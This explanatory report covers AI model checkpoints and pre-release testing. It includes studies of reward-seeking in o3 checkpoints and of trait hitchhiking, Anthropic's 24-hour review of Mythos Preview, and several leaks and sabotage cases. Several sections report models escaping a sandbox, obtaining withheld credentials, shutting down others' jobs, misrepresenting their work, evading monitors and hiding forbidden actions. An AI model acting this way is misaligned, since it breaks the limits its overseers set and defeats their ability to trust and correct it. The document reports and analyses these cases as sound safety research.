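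*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints and found that two methods reduced the harm from long pre-training. One moves gradually from the pre-training objective to the new one, and the other mixes in some pre-training examples throughout fine-tuning. The second method requires suitable pre-training data, which the developer has but a thief may not have.

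Earlier checkpoints also have simpler advantages. For someone who wants Olmo 3 for mathematics and doesn't need it to handle long documents, the checkpoint after mid-training, which scored 59.8, is better than the finished base model, which scored 54.4. The smallest OLMo 2 model's how-to score also fell slightly in post-training, from 6.39 to 5.96. A checkpoint from before post-training normally has no trained refusals to remove.

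### How behaviour changes during reinforcement learning

A model's behaviour can change during training in ways that its test scores don't show. For example, if a developer rewards a model for code that passes tests, the model might learn to write the code the developer wants, or it might learn to write whatever the grading program rewards. The resulting behaviour is identical as long as the program rewards what the developer intended.

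In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception and related problems, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed to match. They call the tendency to follow the grader "reward-seeking". They mainly studied four checkpoints, from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training.

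The method starts with thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second set reverses the two preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy writes in a given style when it believes the grader likes that style, and $R_2$ is how often the second does so when it believes the users like it, the measure is

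$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used three choices of style in which neither option was better, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four sources of preferences: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of source pair (six), style choice (three) and direction (two), which made 36 models per checkpoint and 144 in all.

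Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pair that included the grader. The other pairs changed comparatively little. This is good evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better, because better absorption should have widened the gap in every pair. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and weaker or uncertain on the other two.

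A further experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and by 68 late in it. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The comparison is imperfect because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

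Reading only the models' reasoning would have been less informative, because the early and late checkpoints each mentioned graders in about 30% of transcripts on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking. However, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about being in a test or in training had increased during reinforcement learning of frontier models.

The researchers tried the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. The method mostly identified which was which, but did poorly with the version trained to please users. It also picked out models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. The method therefore probably measures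 something real. However, the o3 evidence comes from a single run of one model family, and other runs could turn out differently.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment for a training course, using Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is very different from o3. It is far smaller, had ordinary fine-tuning and preference tuning before reinforcement learning, and almost certainly had much less reinforcement learning. The negative result could mean that reward-seeking needs a lot of reinforcement learning, or that something about OpenAI's run was unusual.

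Behaviour can also improve during training. Anthropic observed misbehaviour in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview that was rarer in later ones, so a developer's checkpoints can behave better or worse than the model it releases.

### Why unrewarded traits can spread

A developer may never reward a trait and still end up with more of it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if not, and let $\omega$ be the probability of that response under the new checkpoint divided by its probability under the old one. The change in how common the trait is, $\Delta T$, is then

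$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the covariance over the old checkpoint's responses. Suppose that training rewards correctness and not flattery, but the 40% of responses that flatter the user also tend to be correct, so training makes each of them 6% more likely. The covariance is $0.4 \times 1.06 - 0.4 = 0.024$, so flattery rises to 42.4% of responses.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion weights. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test questions. The equation closely predicted the rise in this behaviour from one checkpoint to the next.

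Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. Roughly, if a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced in 1% of the training, but working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it.

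*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking take over even when it starts out very rare. This would help explain why o3 showed the tendency and Olmo 3 didn't, but nobody has yet tested that explanation by varying the tasks in a frontier run.

### What researchers need from saved checkpoints

Calculating the covariance in Soubki and colleagues' equation requires scoring the same responses with two successive checkpoints. The estimate is more reliable when the checkpoints are close together, because a few responses whose probability has changed enormously can otherwise dominate it. For the o3 study, the researchers had to fine-tune each checkpoint dozens of times, which requires more access than sending prompts to old versions.

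A developer that has deleted a checkpoint could train the model again, but this would be very expensive and might not produce the same model. *The Butterfly Effect* found that small differences early in training can lead to quite different networks. The original checkpoint may be the only usable evidence for a question that someone thinks of a year later.

The number of checkpoints researchers need depends on their question. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) studied how models learn grammar and meaning, using 42 checkpoints from Olmo 3's three base-training stages, closely spaced at the beginning and end of pre-training. One checkpoint per stage can be enough to find out which stage introduced a behaviour. *Coopshift* (2026) studied how post-training affects cooperation between models by comparing base, fine-tuned and further-trained versions from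 seven open families, 21 checkpoints in all. The researchers had to check each family's ancestry. One developer, for example, had released two similar base models, only one of which was the parent of the fine-tuned version. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) identifies each checkpoint it uses by recording a hash, a short code that changes if the files do. Unlike file size, a hash can distinguish two steps of the same run.

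Published checkpoints also let people without large budgets check the results. The analysis in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers dozens of checkpoints, including 37 from the first 36,000 steps of a small OLMo 2 model, and took about six hours on an Apple graphics chip. Vigji's replication began as part of a course. Outsiders could take part in the o3 research only by working with OpenAI. This is a strong argument for keeping a well-chosen selection of checkpoints and giving some outside researchers access to them, but a weaker one for publishing frontier checkpoints, because researchers could do much of the same work on the developer's own machines.

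The results on open models may not fully apply to frontier models, and the errors could go either way. Larger models reach a given skill earlier in training, so experiments on small ones may understate what an early frontier checkpoint can do. But frontier developers put much more effort into post-training, so a base checkpoint may have a smaller share of the final model's abilities than Olmo 3's did. The open experiments also mostly use school-style questions and short tasks, which give little evidence of when a model becomes able to help with a cyberattack or work alone for a day. A developer could find out by testing its own saved checkpoints for these abilities.

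## Developers' reports on testing and using snapshots before release

Developers of closed models test their checkpoints during training, and their staff use some of them for everyday work. Outsiders learn about this mostly from system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, has an unusually full account of how the company began using an unfinished model internally and what went wrong.

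### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could immediately use it in agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which it takes many actions without a person approving them first. A snapshot that behaved badly could therefore affect the company's own systems from its first day in use.

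Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a step. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the first deployable version, and nobody could use it in the company's agents. Staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Anthropic lists these among them:

- a large automated audit, in which another model put the snapshot through many invented situations
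- a version of the audit that suppressed the snapshot's internal signs of recognising a test
- tests of abilities that would help a model evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much reasoning the model could do without writing any of it down
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents, under monitoring
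- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined its findings into one recommendation. Research leadership reviewed it and approved the model for use in agents, and wider internal use began on 24 February. In describing the process, Anthropic mentions no outside tester and no required approval from anyone outside research leadership. By contrast, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision when Anthropic updates its published risk assessment for a new model. The one-day testing period was also far shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for many evaluations, although Anthropic intended only a coarse check for the most acute dangers.

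The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning stable aims of the model's own that conflict with what its developer wants. The snapshot refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes reading a model's written reasoning a less reliable way to spot a bad plan. It misrepresented its work, for example by claiming steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it had recognised as wrong. Anthropic judged that people could still detect this behaviour, though less easily than before, and went ahead.

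### What staff found afterwards

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff began using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all, including all the most severe, involved versions earlier than the final snapshot.

In one test, a simulated user asked an earlier version to try to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. It did not reach the more secure systems that held its weights, which were separate from that computer. In other incidents, earlier versions obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, published internal technical material against the user's wishes, and shut down many colleagues' evaluation jobs when asked to stop one. In a few cases, the model took an action it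 appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

Anthropic estimated how common such behaviour was by having an automated system read records of internal use:

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round restrictions to finish a user's task | Under 0.01% of outputs | Earlier versions and, less often, the final one |
| Starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of outputs | Earlier versions and, less often, the final one |
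| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of outputs | Earlier and final |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of outputs | Earlier only |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts | Earlier only |

These rates are low, but agents produce many outputs. If a company's staff and agents generated a hypothetical million outputs a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases a day. The rates also include only the cases that the automated system recognised.

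Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Anthropic's usual audit of a later model, Mythos 5, had about 2,900 sessions. An audit of that size would have a 25% chance of catching behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and a 0.3% chance of catching behaviour that occurs once in a million. To have a 95% chance of catching the rarer behaviour, testers would need about three million sessions. Real audits have a better chance because they use situations that invite misbehaviour. However, Anthropic found that its automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long sessions on a networked computer, where the worst incidents occurred.

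Anthropic gives two further reasons: restricting access to a small group made the test safer, but also less varied than real use, and the 24-hour limit led the team to concentrate on blatant failures. The company plans to rehearse future reviews on an even earlier snapshot, so that technical problems don't use up the 24 hours, and to run more tests inside the agent software that staff actually use.

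The model had shown some warning signs in training. Anthropic had an automated system summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions to reach the internet, and in about 0.01% it succeeded, always to finish its task. The method was the same one it later used to escape from the closed-off computer. The sample covers much of the training process, so some of these episodes may date from after staff began using the model. Anthropic was concerned about such behaviour at the time but couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work.

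Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much of this kind of risk the earlier versions posed when it first put them into internal use. It argues that the risk was "ultimately manageable" and that the model was very valuable to its staff, but adds that a surprise of this kind "sets a concerning precedent". The claim that the risk was manageable is plausible, since the reported incidents did limited damage and none exposed the weights, but Anthropic could establish this only by using the earlier versions despite the risk.

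Checking only whether a snapshot behaved better than the previous model would not have prevented this. On tests that measure a model's tendencies separately from its abilities, every version of Mythos Preview that staff used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. The danger came from the model's greater skill and from staff trusting it with harder tasks and checking it less often.

Internal use also helped make the final version safer, because Anthropic changed the training several times in response to the incidents. The versions involved in the worst incidents predated some of the most effective changes. Staff were in effect testing the model as they worked, and most of the risk fell on the company's own systems and data. Some outside pilot users also had earlier versions, but reported no serious incidents of this kind.

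### Which snapshot the published results describe

Unless a system card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot. Anthropic states this rule in its cards for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It makes sense for customers, who will only ever use the final version. The exceptions are mostly tests of dangerous abilities, as in the assessments of chemical and biological risk for the first two models:

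| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | An earlier helpful-only version |
| Probing by experts, and trials with human participants | An earlier helpful-only version | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version |
| Grounds for applying the results to the final version | Similar scores on automated tests | An expectation that abilities were broadly similar |

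Trials with people take weeks, so testers have to start before training ends. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose an earlier snapshot partly based on its automated test scores, then checked that it was about as capable as the final model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly compare the snapshot with the final model. The evidence that the tested snapshot was as capable as the released model was therefore weaker for Mythos 5 in June than for Mythos Preview in April, even though Mythos 5 came much closer to Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons.

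On Mythos Preview's automated biological tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, a cautious measure of ability that covers intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. Its main behavioural scores, however, describe the final snapshot rather than the worst-behaved one in use. Readers can therefore get a fair idea of the most that any tested version could do, but they have to rely on selected incidents to judge how earlier versions behaved.

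Outside testers ran some of the cybersecurity tests of Mythos Preview on an early snapshot. The snapshot completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which no other frontier model had done. But it failed a simulation of an industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a closed-off computer for tests). Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cybersecurity skills. The early snapshot already had much of that skill, so a thief could have gained it by stealing the snapshot instead of the final weights.

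Helpful-only versions have similar abilities to fully trained versions but behave very differently. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could run a covert campaign on simulated social media to discourage people from voting. The helpful-only version met 67.1% of the criteria for success, while the fully trained versions refused almost immediately. The helpful-only version of the later Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher level of manipulation risk. The company called this result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people.

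To check its own reporting on Mythos 5, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the system card's alignment section. Mythos Preview wrote that the section was fair, but that it covered the model as released and not every problem staff had found and fixed during development. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable but slightly too positive. The point about the section's scope is correct and applies to system cards generally, although an AI model from the same company is not an independent auditor.

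### Outside tests and other developers

Outside testers sometimes get only an early version of a model. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. In the model's system card, published that May, Anthropic reported that Apollo had advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally" because it deceived so often when deception would help it reach its goal.

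Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of early snapshots. It said this was mostly because these versions deferred far too readily to the system prompt, the standing instructions that set up a model for a task. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal regardless of the consequences. Anthropic reported that it had largely corrected the excessive deference by release. This explanation is reasonable, and later experience with Mythos Preview also suggests that late changes in training can greatly improve behaviour. However, the evidence that the final version was acceptable came mainly from Anthropic, because Apollo had assessed the early snapshot.

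Apollo's advice also covered internal use, and outside groups rarely give developers such advice about a particular checkpoint. At the time, Anthropic let staff start using a snapshot based on the company's own tests alone.

OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024, distinguished a "near-final checkpoint" from the released version. Outside testers used the near-final checkpoint, and so did OpenAI in its own tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, so the earlier results still applied. The gap between the tested and released versions was wider for GPT-4 in 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions for the ability to act autonomously but did not have the final one.

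Testing a near-final checkpoint is sensible if the last stage of training changes the model little. The developer judges whether it does, usually by comparing scores on quick automated tests. Those scores are better evidence that two versions have similar abilities than that they behave alike in long, unsupervised work.

According to Google DeepMind's reports on its Gemini models, the teams that build a model test its safety throughout training. People outside those teams run separate "assurance" tests at major milestones and share only general findings with the builders, so that nobody can train the model to pass the tests. In the first version of its safety framework, from 2024, the company also aimed to test for dangerous abilities after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. This schedule covers intermediate checkpoints, but it is based on training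 progress, not on when staff first use a snapshot. In March 2025 the company also released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before it published a model card, so versions described as unfinished are not always limited to staff and testers.

These examples from OpenAI and Google DeepMind all date from 2025 or earlier, and both companies may have changed their practice since. The examples describe in some detail which checkpoint went through which test, but they include nothing comparable to Anthropic's account of what happened when staff used an unfinished model.

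### Whether Anthropic repeated the review

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would review future models in the same way before using them internally. The Mythos Preview card has a subsection on this review, but the contents pages of the cards for Mythos 5, in June, and Mythos 5.1, in September, list no such subsection. Outsiders therefore have no clear public record of whether the two later models had the same review, or of what it found. The reviews may still have taken place, since a company may stop describing a step once it becomes routine.

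Both cards cover what happened after internal use began. Anthropic reports "substantial internal use" of Mythos 5 snapshots before the release and says it monitored most internal traffic. The model bypassed restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. In one case, a faulty set-up made several agents share a workspace while they worked on mathematics problems, and they began shutting down each other's processes and disguising their own. Users also reported more cases of the model ignoring explicit limits in earlier versions than in later ones.

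Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 again found rare cases of the model bypassing restrictions, at under 0.01% of outputs. Anthropic has continued to publish these rates for internal use. They are quite useful for comparing models, but a rate for a whole model doesn't show which snapshot was responsible or how long staff kept using a snapshot after a problem was discovered. In November 2026 Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

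### How reliable a developer's own account is

A developer writing a system card has the advantage of access to the model, the logs and its own internal discussions, but it also chooses what to include. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing incidents that no outsider could have discovered, which is a reason to trust that its card was not simply advertising. The account was still incomplete, as the company found later in 2026.

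Anthropic has since published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Two of the models, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, were never released to the public. The other two were Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 itself.

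In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early checkpoint of the model before Mythos Preview had broken into real systems in January. It therefore did not know about the incident when it published the Mythos Preview card in April. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of tests with internet access. Staff noticed these tests while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that an initial filter selected, and found no other cases as serious.

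The company also changed its explanation of why the models had attacked real targets. In July it suggested that they believed everything around them was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It now considers its July statement too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, and its preliminary view is that the early checkpoint's incident was no worse than the others. Safeguards mattered more than whether the model was an early checkpoint. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the classifiers that protect released products. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it has studied closely. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before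 running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic has not yet investigated the Opus 4.6 incident as thoroughly as the rest, because it found the incident later and because, it says, the model was an early checkpoint of an older model with a quite different mix of training tasks. The second reason is understandable, since the findings may not apply to current models, but it also means that an intermediate checkpoint can get less scrutiny after an incident than a current product would. METR is to examine all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

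Such outside checks are still rare, and they often come after the company has moved on to another model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on non-public material from Anthropic, but it was out of date by the time Mythos Preview appeared, because it assessed the February 2026 risk report, whose most capable model was Opus 4.6. METR noted that Anthropic had judged Opus 4.6's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model.

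Anthropic also made a smaller correction three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, clarifying that its attempts to defeat a monitoring system had covered one key component, not the whole system. Readers could not have discovered this themselves. The best reading of these documents is that the incidents they describe are real, but statements that nothing worse happened are only as reliable as the company's searches so far.

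### Models that developers hold back

Staff also use some models that never get a final public version. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it calls Model 2 and did not plan to release. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, work with agents and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release. The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

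*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives more of the company's figures. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a general index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Thezvi thinks Model 2 may be a specialised model that would make a poor product, or that Anthropic may have considered it too dangerous to release or feared that it would help competitors. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, a month before publication.

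OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were increased deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. In November the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The case is good evidence that poor results in alignment tests can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. It is not evidence about internal use, which is a separate decision.

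Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some staff thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

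OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the suggestion of internal-only use by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself, and that it might slow down or hold models back even if that had downsides. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that such models exist. The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The number of sources makes it unlikely that only a few people are concerned, but the article gives no test results that would let an outsider judge how hard the models are to control.

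Anthropic's answer fits its experience with Mythos Preview, where the worst incidents happened inside the company and involved versions that the public never used. Holding a model back protects people from misuse by customers, but it doesn't by itself prevent theft of the weights or mistakes by agents with access to the company's own systems. Unreleased models also do important work, so a company has strong reasons to keep them running.

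Developers disclose far less about what happens to the weights afterwards. After the incident involving its internal research model, Anthropic ran that model again from different points in the transcript to see whether it would act differently, so it must still have had the weights. It also studied the internal activity of earlier Mythos Preview versions during their misbehaviour, which normally requires running the same version again. Anthropic therefore probably kept these snapshots for at least a while after staff stopped using them. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It is unclear whether that promise covers each snapshot that staff used for a week or two.

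Even less is publicly known about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could have deleted the weights, archived them, kept the model for internal work or used it to train others. It could also have continued training from the same weights to make GPT-6.2 Astra, in which case the shelved model would be an intermediate checkpoint of a model the public now uses.

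## Cases of leaked, altered or unapproved use of models before release

The incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview came from the model's own behaviour. People can also cause incidents before a general release by copying the weights, using a model without permission, tampering with training or skipping a required approval. Five such cases from 2022 to 2026 are public and fairly well documented.

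The damage depends on what someone obtains. Someone who steals weights can run the model indefinitely without the developer's safeguards, whereas unauthorised access to a running model lasts only until the developer cuts it off. Stolen code or trade secrets may help a rival build a model, but they don't include a working one.

### Two leaks of model weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Early in March, someone on the anonymous forum 4chan posted a torrent, a peer-to-peer download, of the models. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that it included the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion weights. According to a Vice report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the leak was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model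 had leaked to the public.

These were final weights that Meta was already handing out, so nobody had to break into its systems to get them. The restriction worked only if every recipient kept the files private. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%.

In a letter that June (US Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and how it had tried to prevent redistribution. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They also reported that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. Base models normally comply with such requests, and a stolen pre-training checkpoint probably would too.

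Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. In their letter, the senators asked for information and imposed no penalty. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science, VentureBeat reported.

The second leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. In late January 2024 a user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one test. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

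The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision. Storing 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 2 bytes each but only 35 GB at half a byte each. Quantisation usually loses some accuracy, but it makes a model much easier to copy and run. Another user soon converted the copy to an unquantised format and published it. That format is more convenient for further training, but the conversion can't recover the lost precision.

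Sources disagree about what kind of model this was. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Its pre-training finished the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* instead describes it as a step towards the commercial product Mistral Medium. Mensch's account is better evidence. Customers already had the model, so it was an older finished one, though it could also have been an ancestor of Mistral Medium.

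The leaked model's age didn't make it much less useful. In early user tests, it mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. A developer that protects only its newest model could therefore still lose most of what a thief wants.

Mistral had hidden a watermark in the copy, which can help trace a file. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had led the company to the customer. Mistral didn't publicly name the customer or demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Instead, Mensch commented on the site that the poster "might consider attribution". A company whose model could help with serious cyberattacks would have reacted very differently, but it couldn't have recalled copies that people had already downloaded.

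### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos Preview to a limited set of organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an anonymous source.

One member of the group that used the model worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's web address by combining this person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

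The group could use the model but didn't obtain its weights. They probably had the final version, since Anthropic had a final snapshot by the day of the announcement. When Bloomberg published its report, the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks and still had access. They reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had noticed the access before journalists asked about it.

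A developer can record every request to a model running on its own or a partner's machines and can withdraw access at any time. These controls are an advantage over sharing the weights, but they depend on someone noticing which requests are unauthorised. The same weakness could expose an intermediate checkpoint. Developers give outside testers and pilot customers access to snapshots, and if a contractor's account can reach them too, hiding the address provides little protection.

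### Alleged sabotage of training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and accused the intern of sabotaging model training in June and July. In an internal notice, the company alleged that the intern had written and modified code to attack a research project's training tasks, which wasted computing resources. Marketing-Interactive reported that the alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the team divided its resources.

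The case became public in October, when rumours spread on social media that the damage involved thousands of GPUs and more than $10 million. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern but disputed the scale of the damage. It told the BBC, in a statement quoted by eWeek, that the intern was on an advertising technology team and had no experience with its AI Lab.

ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The main claim was about a ninth of the rumoured loss. According to TechNode (2024), the company maintained that the sabotage had not affected its official projects or other business. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) says it is unusual in China to sue an intern, and for so much. Almost everything publicly known about the intern's conduct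 comes from ByteDance, so it is best treated as an allegation.

The models were still in training, so any checkpoints from the affected runs would have been intermediate. However, the published allegations concern code and training tasks, not the theft of weights or the editing of saved checkpoints.

Sabotage can still damage checkpoints indirectly, because whatever happens during a run affects every later checkpoint. Engineers who discover sabotage need a checkpoint from before it began to find out what changed and to resume training. ByteDance's practice of keeping every checkpoint would help. A developer that kept only its latest five hourly saves could go back about five hours, which is far too little if the tampering had lasted for weeks. The alleged sabotage wasted resources, which people tend to notice. A change that made a model slightly less honest without slowing training would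 be harder to find.

### An early GPT-4 in Bing

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on members of the public in India. Some of the results came from what the company later called "an early version of the model which eventually became GPT-4", which it used without the approval that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to require. This is the only one of the five cases that clearly involved the use of an intermediate checkpoint of a frontier model.

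OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft has written that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, and that the board reviews sufficiently capable models before their first release or "downstream deployment". The board had not reviewed the Indian test beforehand but approved it later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. He had heard that the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company investigated further and confirmed that it had, according to an update to the article (Roose, 2024).

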